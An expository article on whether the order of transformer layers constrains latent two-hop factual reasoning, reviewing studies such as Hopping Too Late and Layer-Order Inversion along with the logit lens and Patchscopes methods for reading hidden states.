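# Two-hop reasoning inside language models as evidence that the order of layers matters

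## Two-hop questions and how a transformer processes them

A language model that correctly completes the sentence "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" writes "Yoko Ono". Two facts lead to that answer: John Lennon performed *Imagine*, and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used this sentence as the running example in *Hopping Too Late*, a study of how models combine facts. For the study, they built 82,020 sentences of the same form from the public database Wikidata.

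Each of the two facts corresponds to a hop, which is a step from one entity through a relation to another. The first hop goes from *Imagine*, through "performer", to John Lennon, and the second goes from Lennon, through "spouse", to Yoko Ono. A two-hop question chains two such facts, so that the answer to the first is the subject of the second. Researchers count an unfinished sentence as a question because the model has to complete it. Lennon, who connects the two hops but is never named in the sentence, is called the bridge entity.

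A model can answer a two-hop question with or without writing down the bridge entity. If it first writes "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon", only a single-hop question about his spouse remains. Text that gives the intermediate steps before the answer is called chain of thought (CoT). If the model instead writes "Yoko" straight away, any use it made of Lennon took place in its internal calculations, which is called latent reasoning. The order of layers matters mainly for latent reasoning, because a model that writes no intermediate steps has only its layers to work with.

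A correct answer of "Yoko Ono" is weak evidence that the model took both steps, since it may associate Ono directly with the song. Biran and colleagues therefore excluded every case in which a model still answered correctly when the prompt omitted the first relation ("The spouse of *Imagine* is") or the song ("The spouse of the performer is").

### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that extend a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If each word counts as one token, the *Imagine* sentence has eight tokens and therefore eight positions. At every position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that initially encodes little more than the token itself. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest LLaMA 2 model in the study by Biran and colleagues has 32 layers, and the largest LLaMA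 3 model has 80.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can receive information from the vector at "Imagine". The MLP then works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, and this running sum at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token.

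A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, a study of chains of family relations, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) allowed only one-token answers to keep the whole computation inside a single pass.

### What a layer can read

The equations for a layer are short. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give them in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In simpler symbols, write $x_{l,i}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The layer first computes the contribution of attention, $A$, then that of the MLP, $M$, and adds both to the vector it received:

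$$A = \mathrm{Attention}_l\left(x_{l-1,1}, \ldots, x_{l-1,i}\right)$$

$$M = \mathrm{MLP}_l\left(x_{l-1,i} + A\right)$$

$$x_{l,i} = x_{l-1,i} + A + M$$ Everything in the argument about order rests on the indices. Attention at layer $l$ takes its input from layer $l-1$, and only from positions 1 to $i$. So a layer at a given position reads only what the layers below it wrote, at that position and earlier ones.

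The MLP also receives the attention output of its own layer, at its own position, so a single layer can perform an attention step followed by an MLP step. Some models can't do this. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, attention and the MLP run in parallel, and both take their input from the previous layer.

Suppose that a 32-layer model first forms a usable representation of John Lennon at the output of layer 12, at the position of "Imagine". Only layers 13 to 32 can use it, at "Imagine" and at every later position, which in this sentence means "is". Layer 5 at "is" cannot get it from "Imagine", even though "Imagine" comes earlier in the sentence, because layer 5 reads the output of layer 4 at that position, where the representation has not yet formed. If the representation first formed at the output of layer 30, the model would have only two layers left to find the spouse.

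The same indices limit where the first hop can happen. The words "spouse" and "performer" come before "Imagine", so the vectors at their positions never contain anything about the song. The first hop can therefore happen only at the positions of "Imagine" and "is".

Writing a token removes this restriction. Once the model has written "John Lennon", layer 1 can read the name in the next forward pass. A standard transformer has no other route from later layers back to earlier ones, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times in one pass, are an exception. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be one, but Raschka, who writes about model architectures, noted in September 2026 that this was based on press reports that OpenAI had not confirmed.

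### Why a longer prompt does not help

Adding twenty filler words after "is" would give the model twenty more positions to compute at, but each could use the representation of Lennon only from layer 13 up. Extra tokens add width, meaning more work done in parallel, but not serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

The depth does grow slightly with the length of the text, because attention has to sum over more positions and a longer sum takes more rounds of pairwise addition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues broke Google's Gemma 3 models down into operations on at most two numbers and counted the longest chain. For the smallest model, with $T$ tokens of text, their upper bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$. Going from 32 tokens to 32,768 raises that bound from 4,410 to 4,490, less than two percent. The number of layers has a much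 larger effect. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) computed a closely related measure for many open-weight models in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* and found that it correlates strongly with layer count, with some exceptions among newer designs.

Limited evidence from experiments with filler tokens is consistent with this picture. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), small models learned to use meaningless filler tokens on a task whose steps can run in parallel, but models trained on demonstrations whose steps depended on earlier results failed to use them. The proofs in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) make the same distinction between padding, which controls the width of the computation, and looping, which controls its depth.

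Fillers might still help with a two-hop question by giving the model extra positions, and so more attempts at a look-up that it can already make from layer 13 up, but they cannot make the bridge entity available at layer 5.

### Where a model looks up a fact

Research on single facts gives some reason to doubt that a model can look up any fact at any layer. If it could, twenty remaining layers would be plenty.

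Researchers usually attribute factual recall to the MLP layers. One part of an MLP responds to a pattern in the incoming vector, and a second part adds the information that training has associated with that pattern. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Golden Gate Bridge. A strong response to the bridge can add at once that it is in San Francisco, that it opened in 1937 and that Joseph Strauss designed it.

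Meng and colleagues looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They gave it 1,000 factual statements, scrambled the vectors for the subject's name (such as "the Space Needle"), and then restored one internal vector at a time to measure how much of the correct prediction came back. Scrambling lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at layer 15 on the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs in a group of neighboring layers, the MLPs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in a range of middle layers recall facts about the subject.

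A year later, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced part of the process to lower layers. They switched off the MLP output of ten consecutive layers at the subject's last token and counted how many words related to the subject they could still read from that token's vector in higher layers. Switching off the early MLPs reduced the count by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent. But they also found that attention in the upper layers usually picks out the attribute that completes the sentence, and that some of these attention heads store subject–attribute pairs in their own weights, so facts are not stored only in MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that storage also varies between models. GPT and LLaMA models relied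 mainly on early MLPs, whereas Qwen models stored a substantial portion of their facts in early attention layers.

The second hop could be harder if the layers that attach facts to "John Lennon" lie mostly in the lower half of the stack and Lennon appears only at layer 12, because many of those layers will have already run. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) describes a similar problem in models that take images. All the text-only models in that study recalled facts at two sites, in early layers at the entity's own tokens and in middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. In LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an already trained text model, only the later site was active when the entity came from a picture.

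The evidence for fixed look-up depths has limits. The later site does exist in text models, so some recall remains possible in late layers. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers, and that the arrangement of those layers has no special role. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and others that changed a model's facts by editing weights at layers other than those where tracing had located them. The safe conclusion is that a given fact may not be retrievable at every layer, but these studies alone don't show which layers could retrieve Lennon's spouse.

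### The compositionality gap

Interest in all this began with a failure. In 2022 Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often answered both single-hop questions correctly and still missed the combined one. Press and colleagues named the shortfall the compositionality gap. As a share of the cases in which the model has both facts, it is

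$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{cases with both hops and the combined question right}}{\text{cases with both hops right}}$$

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the measurement on newer models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72 percent at 1 billion parameters to 39 percent at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74 percent at 1 billion to 49 percent at 32 billion. These results correct an earlier summary in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) that the gap does not shrink with scale. However, the percentages are averages over four tasks, and only two of the tasks chain facts about the world. The other two are arithmetic and translating a word's opposite into Spanish.

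Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared models that write out their reasoning with models of the same generation that do not. The gap was 18 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini and 49 percent for GPT-4o, and 31 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3. If layers were the constraint, writing out the steps would narrow the gap, but the models in each pair also differ in their training.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models, with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, on 20 two-hop chains. The models got nearly all the individual hops right but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions, depending on the model and the phrasing. Typically, they went wrong by giving the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. These mistakes suggest that the models completed the first hop but not the second.

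Still, a gap of this sort does not prove that the first result came too late. *Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that the measure mixes failures to combine facts with failures to know them reliably. A model may answer a single-hop question correctly once but get it wrong when it is reworded. The paper proposes checking each fact across several paraphrases before counting a miss as a failure of composition.

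Under the visibility rule, a model that uses Lennon to find Ono must do the second look-up in a later layer than the first, but the rule doesn't require this order of a model that gets from *Imagine* to Ono by another route. Researchers who look inside trained models often find the bridge entity at lower layers and the answer at higher ones. Must every solution a transformer could use follow that order, or is it just the order that training usually produces?

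## What it would mean for the order of stages to be compulsory

"Order" in a two-hop question can refer to four claims, two of which are trivial. The first is that layers run in a fixed sequence, which is true of every standard transformer by construction, even one with random weights that can't answer anything. The second is that looking up Lennon's spouse has to wait until Lennon has been identified. Palmer and Kimchi (1986) included a general form of this among the assumptions of the information-processing approach in psychology: an operation produces no output until its input is available and it has had time to process that input. Together these two claims imply the visibility rule, but they don't establish whether any real model uses Lennon to find Ono.

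Observed order is the finding that Lennon appears at a lower layer than Ono in a given model. Such a claim needs evidence, but even when true it does not show that the model used Lennon to reach Ono. The model might retrieve Lennon as one of many facts about the song and reach Ono through a direct association between the song and Ono, and Lennon would still appear at the lower layer.

The order of stages is compulsory if no working solution available to the model merges, reverses or skips them. Observing a model follow the order, however often, can't show that the order is compulsory, because that depends on solutions the model doesn't use.

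### The "too late" argument

Biran and colleagues began from the hypothesis that a model activates the same "knowledge-extraction module" twice, once for each hop. If the second activation has to take place in higher layers, and those layers lack the needed fact, the model fails even though it can answer both single-hop questions. Their reasoning has three premises:

- *Location:* the model can retrieve the second fact only at certain layers. Let $m$ be the highest of them.
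- *Input:* this retrieval takes the bridge entity as its input.
- *One-way flow:* within a pass, nothing moves from a higher layer to a lower one.

Let $b$ be the lowest layer whose output contains the bridge entity in a form and at a position that the retrieval can use. If $b \geq m$, the model cannot retrieve the second fact through the bridge entity in that pass.

The argument is valid. Say that a retrieval succeeds at layer $l$. By the location premise, $l \leq m$. By the input premise, layer $l$ must receive the bridge entity, and by one-way flow it can only receive it from below, so $b < l$. Every successful retrieval therefore has $b < l \leq m$, which contradicts $b \geq m$. (In models whose MLPs read the attention output of their own layer, attention and the MLP have to count as separate steps, but the proof is the same.)

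Suppose layer 24 of a 32-layer model is the last that can supply Lennon's spouse. If Lennon's identity is available from the output of layer 12, layers 13 to 24 may be able to supply the spouse. If his identity is available only from the output of layer 26, none of the six remaining layers can do so.

So any doubt has to be about the premises. To test the location premise, researchers can supply the bridge entity at different layers and find where the model can no longer produce the second fact, or train small models and check where the facts are stored. If a model could retrieve the fact at every layer, the only limit would be the end of the stack. To test the input premise, they can replace the representation of Lennon with that of another musician, which should change the answer to that musician's spouse. One-way flow needs no test in a standard transformer, but where looping or written-out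 steps remove it, the model should fail less often because it identified the bridge entity too late. Back-patching removes one-way flow artificially by copying a state from a higher layer into a lower one.

A model that identifies the bridge entity too late could still reach the right answer through a shortcut, and a model can fail for reasons unrelated to lateness. Biran and colleagues compared the average layer at which they could first read the bridge entity, at the last token of the song's name, for right and wrong answers. The average was higher for wrong answers in four of the six models, as we would expect if lateness caused errors. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, it rose from 8.9 to 11.9. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it was slightly lower for wrong answers. The averages also don't show where the second fact is stored, and layer 12 of 32 is late only if that fact sits in the layers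 below it or just above it.

### Compulsory for which networks?

The narrowest version of the claim concerns one trained network with fixed weights. If experimenters find that this network can answer only when Lennon is available by layer 23, then the order is compulsory for that network, at least on that question. Another network with the same design might store spouses in later layers, or associate Ono directly with the song.

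A broader version of the claim concerns what training tends to produce in a given architecture. To support it, researchers need many trained networks that differ in their starting weights, data and size. Refuting it would likewise take many networks that solve the task another way, not just one.

The broadest version of the claim covers every possible network of a fixed depth, whether or not training would ever find it. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and for ordinary factual questions, a network could simply store "*Imagine*, spouse of performer, Yoko Ono" as a single fact. Storing every combination this way soon becomes impractical. If each of $n$ entities has one answer for each of $r$ relations, there are $nr$ single facts and $nr^2$ two-hop combinations. With 10,000 entities and 20 relations, that makes 200,000 single facts and 4 million two-hop combinations, and there are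 80 million three-hop combinations. But a model needs to store only the combinations that people ask about.

Some pairs of relations also merge without a large table. A model can treat "the mother of the mother of" as a single relation, "the maternal grandmother of", and "add three, then add four" as "add seven". In "the mother of the mother of Anna", it could even merge the relations before it reads the name, because the name comes last. A proof that the stages must stay separate in every network therefore has to exclude such cases, for instance by using a task whose steps can't be combined compactly. Complexity theorists have proved bounds of this general kind.

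### Four accounts of how a model gets to the answer

The best-known account is that the model looks up each hop in turn. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the hop-aligned circuits hypothesis and writes each hop as $e_{i+1} = F_i(e_i, r_i)$, where $e_i$ is the current entity, $r_i$ is the relation, and some subset of the layers carries out $F_i$. On this account, each entity in the chain should first appear at a higher layer than the entity before it.

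A model that answers by one-step association does not use the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues recognized that a model might treat the two relations as one, and wrote that pathways other than the sequential one they studied most likely exist. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yao and others in which models still answered certain multi-hop questions after the experimenters removed the first fact. Models that relied on the first hop should have failed those questions.

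Liu and colleagues favor parallel recall followed by selection, in which the MLPs of lower layers bring up many related entities at once, including some from later hops, and attention in higher layers picks out the answer. Their main evidence comes from questions with up to four hops. They inserted the model's hidden states into a separate prompt and had the model describe what those states contained. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, they could first read the final answer in the last position at layer 4.2 on average, but could not read the first bridge entity in the subject position until layer 5.6. They call this layer-order inversion.

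If the readings are right, the early trace of the answer did not come from a chain through that bridge entity. But the early trace may not have produced the output, since the model could also have reached the answer through the chain in higher layers. The evidence that the early trace matters is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that disrupting the lower layers at the last few positions had a larger effect than disrupting the subject in GPT-J, but a much smaller effect in Llama 3. They found no inversion on two-hop questions, where the averages in Llama 3 were 4.6 for the bridge entity and 10.1 for the answer.

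Their account is also hard to refute. It treats hop-by-hop order as the most probable path of recall and inversion as less probable, so finding either one would be consistent with it.

In a milder sense, "parallel" can mean that a model processes several candidate answers at once. According to *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), the middle layers activate a small set of possible intermediate answers together, such as several countries when the question asks for a capital. On average, a linear transformation of those activations accounted for at least half of the variance in the activations of the final answers. Such a model may still go from countries to capitals in that order.

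In the last account, gradual refinement, the bridge entity forms over many layers, and the second hop starts using it while it is still incomplete. Liu and colleagues compared hidden states in multi-hop questions with those in the corresponding single-hop questions and found that the representations shifted gradually from earlier hops to later ones, which fits this account.

| Account | Reading the hidden states | Replacing the bridge entity | Two facts never combined in training |
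|---|---|---|---|
| Hop-by-hop look-up | Bridge entity at lower layers than the answer | Answer changes to match, if the replacement comes before the second look-up | Succeeds if the second fact is stored high enough |
| One-step association | Bridge entity absent, or present but unused | Answer stays the same | Fails |
| Parallel recall, then selection | Either order | Answer changes only as far as selection depends on the bridge entity | Succeeds only if the answer is among the entities recalled |
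| Gradual refinement | Both strengthen over overlapping layers | Effect shrinks gradually as the replacement comes later | Succeeds if enough layers remain |

Reading hidden states is a poor way to distinguish these accounts, because all four would be compatible with finding a bridge entity at layer 9 and an answer at layer 16.

### Serial and parallel systems that look alike

Cognitive psychologists faced this problem decades earlier. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, defined a serial process as one that finishes each item before starting the next, and a parallel process as one that works on several items at once. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg had people search their short-term memory for an item and found that their reaction time increased linearly with the number of items. Many psychologists took this pattern as a sign that the search was serial.

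A parallel system can produce the same line if its total capacity is limited. Suppose one item takes 40 milliseconds. A serial system needs 200 milliseconds for five items. A parallel system that divides a fixed capacity equally among five items works on each at a fifth of the speed, so it also takes 200 milliseconds. Townsend and others proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent in this way. Two decades later, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called the two kinds "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment.

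In a language model, the layer at which an entity first becomes decodable is much like a reaction time. Two look-ups, one for Lennon and one for Ono, could both start from *Imagine* at layer 1. If the look-up for Ono is harder and takes more layers, Lennon will become decodable first, just as he would if finding Ono required finding Lennon first.

Townsend noted an asymmetry in the psychological evidence that also applies quite well to language models. Rising reaction times are little help in determining whether processing is serial, but flat ones can be strong evidence that it is parallel. Likewise, a bridge entity that appears before the answer is weak evidence for a chain, while an answer that reliably appears first would be strong evidence against one, unless the reading method misses early bridge entities. Townsend also warned that researchers who call a process serial by convention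 soon come to treat this as fact: "The 'as if serial' becomes 'the serial.'"

Psychologists had better tests, such as slowing down two parts of a process separately and then together. If the parts run one after the other, the delays add up, but if they run side by side and the response has to wait for both, the delays partly overlap and the total is smaller. A similar test for layers would delay the appearance of Lennon by, say, five layers. Ono should then appear about five layers later if the second look-up starts only after Lennon appears, and at the same layer as before if it does not.

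Even this would not show that one stage ends before the next begins. In McClelland's 1979 cascade model, every process runs continuously and passes on partial results as they become available. McClelland showed that slowing two processes should have additive effects on reaction time in a cascade too, so additive delays do not establish separate stages. In a transformer, the equivalent would be a second hop that starts from a partial representation of Lennon, perhaps little more than "British rock musician", and narrows its candidates as that representation becomes more specific. The second hop would still depend on the first, but no single layer would separate them.

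A system may also work serially without having to. Miller et al. (2004) argued that people doing two tasks at once might process them one after the other because it is more efficient, even if they could process them in parallel. Training could likewise favor a chain of steps because it takes less storage than a table of combinations. The order would then be regular but not compulsory.

### When order is part of a mechanism

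Philosophers of science have asked what makes order part of an explanation. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. The order of the activities is part of this organization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this definition among the three most cited characterizations of mechanisms.

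In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, Craver (2001) used criteria from the philosopher William Wimsatt to compare the circulation of the blood with a glass of gin. Stirring the gin rearranges its parts but leaves the volume unchanged. But blood has to pass through the lungs before the heart sends it to the rest of the body, and Craver wrote that one could not change the order of the stages without "gumming up the works (or making it a different mechanism entirely)". For two-hop questions, the order is compulsory if every rearrangement stops the model from answering correctly. If some rearrangement gives a different mechanism that still answers "Yoko Ono", the original mechanism needs the order but the task does not.

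Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* offers a test for whether something is a component of a mechanism. In Baumgartner and Casini's (2025) summary, intervening on the whole phenomenon must be able to change the part, and changing the part must be able to change the phenomenon. The model's representation of Lennon passes if a different song title changes the representation and replacing the representation changes the answer. A representation that merely accompanies the answer fails the second condition. But passing shows only that the model uses the representation, which could be one clue among several for selecting from candidates the model has already recalled.

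An experiment that tests the effect of order should change only when the bridge entity becomes available. This follows from Woodward's (2000) definition of an intervention, which changes one variable in such a way that any change in a second variable comes entirely from the change in the first. Swapping layers 10 and 20 doesn't meet that standard well because it also gives both layers inputs unlike those they received in training, so a wrong answer could come from either the new order or the unfamiliar inputs. Inserting an intact representation of Lennon at different layers comes closer, although a representation taken from one layer may not suit another.

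Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, adds that it must be possible in principle to change how one part of a mechanism behaves without changing the others. His full condition, quoted in the essay *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011), also requires a model of a mechanism to show how manipulating the components or their inputs changes the overall output. Hop-by-hop look-up easily meets this condition, because an experimenter could disable the look-up of performers and leave the look-up of spouses intact.

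Gradual refinement may not have separate stages. Machamer and colleagues observed that scientists often divide continuous processes into discrete stages for convenience. Their example is the opening of a channel in a nerve cell's membrane, which they describe in numbered steps even though they say it is more accurately one continuous process. If the same layers refine the model's representation of Lennon and retrieve Ono, and no intervention can alter one activity without the other, then "first hop" and "second hop" are convenient labels for parts of one process, and the model has no separate stages to put in a compulsory order.

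## Reading the bridge entity and the answer from hidden states

Researchers have to turn hidden states, the vectors at each position after each layer, into words before they can say that John Lennon appears at one layer and Yoko Ono at another. Most of the evidence on two-hop questions comes from two methods for doing this, the logit lens and Patchscopes, which can give locations many layers apart for the same entity.

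### The logit lens

At the end of a forward pass, the model rescales the vector from the last layer and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same operations to a vector from a lower layer. With $x_{l,i}$ again standing for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$,

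$$p_{l,i} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W \cdot \mathrm{norm}(x_{l,i})\right)$$

To look for Lennon at layer 12, a researcher takes the vector at "Imagine", computes these probabilities from it and checks where "John" ranks. This can work because all the layers write to the same residual stream, so what layer 12 adds may already be in the form that the output step uses.

A hidden state may also represent the bridge entity in a form that the logit lens can't read. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, two families of open models. Even where the lens seems to work, its results are hard to interpret because of representational drift, meaning that the same feature can be represented differently at different layers. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a separate translation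 for each layer. Drift is worst in the lower layers, so if the logit lens doesn't find Lennon at layer 5, the hidden state there may still represent him.

### Patchscopes

Patchscopes uses the model itself as the translator. For the *Imagine* question, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the question and save the vector at "Imagine" after some layer, say layer 9.
2. Start a second run on an unrelated prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends in a placeholder, "x".
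3. At some layer of the second run, replace the vector at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the second run continue and write text. If it names John Lennon, count him as decodable at layer 9.

The three descriptions lead the model to treat "x" as another thing to name and describe. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the logit lens is a special case of this method, in which the saved vector goes in at the top, with no layers left to process it. When the vector goes in lower down, the remaining layers can convert it into the output format, much as they would in an ordinary run. This is the main reason Patchscopes can read entities in lower layers where the logit lens misses them.

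One example follows the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" through Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA. The vector at the last token of the name produced a description of a country at layers 1 to 3, a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6. So a model may need several layers to identify the entity a name refers to before it can retrieve facts about it.

The advantage in low layers doesn't extend to every task. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a Patchscopes prompt to predict a model's next token. In all four models they tested, the prompt beat the logit lens from layer 10 upward but only matched it in earlier layers.

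They also warned that the layers after the insertion can add information that the saved vector did not contain. On a two-hop question, a vector that encodes only the song could lead the second run to write "*Imagine* is a song by John Lennon", so the first hop would happen in the second run. If the scoring accepts Lennon's name anywhere in the text, Lennon will seem to be encoded at a lower layer than the one where the original run retrieved his name. Similarly, a vector that encodes Lennon and "spouse" can lead the second run to supply Ono, which makes the answer seem to be encoded at a lower layer than it was.

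### The first large test

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test, using the logit lens, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and ran them on the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In one such prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

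Their measure for the first hop, the entity recall score, is the logarithm of the logit-lens probability of "Stevie" at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'". A single score means little, so they compared it with the score for a prompt that no longer referred to Stevie Wonder. They changed either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). By chance, the original score would be higher half the time. At the best layer of the 7B model, it was higher in 71 percent of cases when they changed the song and 63 percent when they changed the relation. In the 70B model, these figures rose to 78 and 76 percent.

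For the second hop, they compared the output probabilities for the two-hop prompt, $p_2$, with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", $p_1$. The consistency score is

$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2), \qquad H(q,p) = -\sum_t p(t)\log q(t)$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. The more alike the two sets of probabilities are, the higher the score tends to be. Yang and colleagues then nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall of Wonder fastest and checked whether $C$ increased as well. At the best layer it did so in 64 percent of cases for the 7B model, 65 percent for 13B and 61 percent for 70B, where chance is again 50 percent. The evidence for the first hop therefore grew with model size, while the evidence for the second did not.

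In the 7B model, when the song was changed, prompts passed both tests at the same layer in up to 46 percent of cases, against 25 percent by chance. But two unrelated tests with pass rates of 71 and 64 percent would both be passed about 45 percent of the time, so the joint figure adds almost no information beyond the separate rates. Success rates also varied widely by question type. For questions about the president of a country identified by its anthem, the first test succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

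These results give little information about order. When the song changed, first-hop recall in the 7B model peaked at layer 31. Yang and colleagues count from zero, so this is the last of the 32 layers, where the logit lens shows the model's own prediction of the next word. The model has no later layer in which to look up Wonder's mother, so a peak in the recall score is a poor guide to when the bridge entity first becomes available.

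### The bridge entity before the answer

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for that first moment. The two shortcut filters left 86 to 90 percent of their 82,020 Wikidata questions, depending on the model. From these they took the questions that the model answered correctly both in full and for the first hop alone, and sampled up to 100 for each type of bridge entity. This left 172 to 656 questions for each of the six models.

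They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") and for both the bridge entity and the answer at the last token of the prompt ("is"). They inserted each saved vector at every layer of the reading prompt and sampled three continuations each time. If any continuation named the entity, they counted the entity as decodable at the layer the vector came from. The table gives the average first layer at which each entity was decodable for correctly answered questions, with the share of questions in which the reading succeeded.

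| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Answer at "is" | Bridge entity at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (56%) | 16.2 (73%) | 15.3 (41%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 16.9 (71%) | 18.2 (34%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 13.5 (74%) | 14.3 (37%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 30.7 (86%) | 35.2 (46%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) | 11.4 (75%) |
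| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 13.5 (77%) | 12.2 (66%) |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at "Imagine" an average of 3.6 to 9.2 layers before the answer appears at "is". Biran and colleagues took this as evidence that the model identifies Lennon at "Imagine" in lower layers, attention then carries information about him to "is", and the model identifies Ono there.

The last column fits this explanation less well. If the model copied Lennon to "is" and then looked up his spouse there, Lennon should be readable at "is" before Ono. In three of the six models, including both LLaMA 3 models, he becomes readable there later than she does. The copy might carry only the features of Lennon that the second hop needs, too few for the reading prompt to produce his name. Or the second hop might begin at "Imagine", since "spouse" comes earlier in the sentence. We can't determine from the averages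 which of these is right.

Another weakness is that the readings often fail. Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 41 to 78 percent of all cases, including questions the models got wrong, and in 46 percent of the cases that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly. They regard these rates as lower bounds, because a reading method can miss an entity that is present. Even if they are right, for more than half of LLaMA 3 8B's correct answers the readings at "Imagine" give no layer for the bridge entity that could be compared with the answer's layer.

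The averages also cover different sets of questions. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity was decodable at "Imagine" in 46 percent of the questions and the answer at "is" in 74 percent, so both were decodable in at least 20 percent and at most 46 percent. Comparing the averages of 8.9 and 13.5 does not show how many individual questions follow the expected order.

The first layer at which the answer can be read also depends on the method. Biran and colleagues projected the separate contributions of attention and the MLP at the last token onto the vocabulary, as in the logit lens. In LLaMA 2 13B, the MLP's contribution first favored the predicted token at layer 33.1 on average, about 16 layers after the layer where Patchscopes first found the answer. Part of this gap reflects a real difference between layers, since a model can encode an answer well before it starts to promote that answer in the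 output.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues applied the same reading prompt to MQuAKE, a dataset of two- to four-hop questions that lists all the intermediate entities for each question. They studied the questions that each model answered correctly both in full and hop by hop. There were 233 two-hop, 133 three-hop and 42 four-hop questions for GPT-J, and 609, 330 and 275 for Llama 3 8B.

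Patchscopes often produces random text from low layers, and a common name in that text, such as a country or city, can match the right entity by accident. Liu and colleagues tried to remove such matches by measuring how similar each output was to the original question. Their global filter kept the most similar 10 percent of outputs across the whole data set, and their local filter kept the most similar 10 percent for each question. The table shows the average layer at which the first bridge entity first appears in outputs from the end of the subject's name, and the same average for the final answer in outputs from the last token.

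| Questions | Raw: bridge, answer | Global filter: bridge, answer | Local filter: bridge, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.4, 8.4 | 5.3, 9.6 | 4.9, 9.5 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.4, 9.5 | 4.9, 11.9 | 4.6, 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.6, 10.1 | 6.3, 12.2 | 5.4, 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.6, 4.2 | 5.9, 5.8 | 5.9, 5.1 |

The two-hop questions show the same order that Biran and colleagues found, although in Llama 3 8B both entities can be decoded three to four layers lower than on the Wikidata questions. The layer at which a bridge entity becomes decodable evidently varies with the questions, even within one model.

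Among these averages, the order is reversed only for Llama 3's four-hop questions. The difference is 1.4 layers in the raw readings, 0.8 with the local filter and 0.2 with the global one. The averages for Llama 3's three-hop questions are in the expected order, but only narrowly, at 4.1 and 4.6 in the raw readings.

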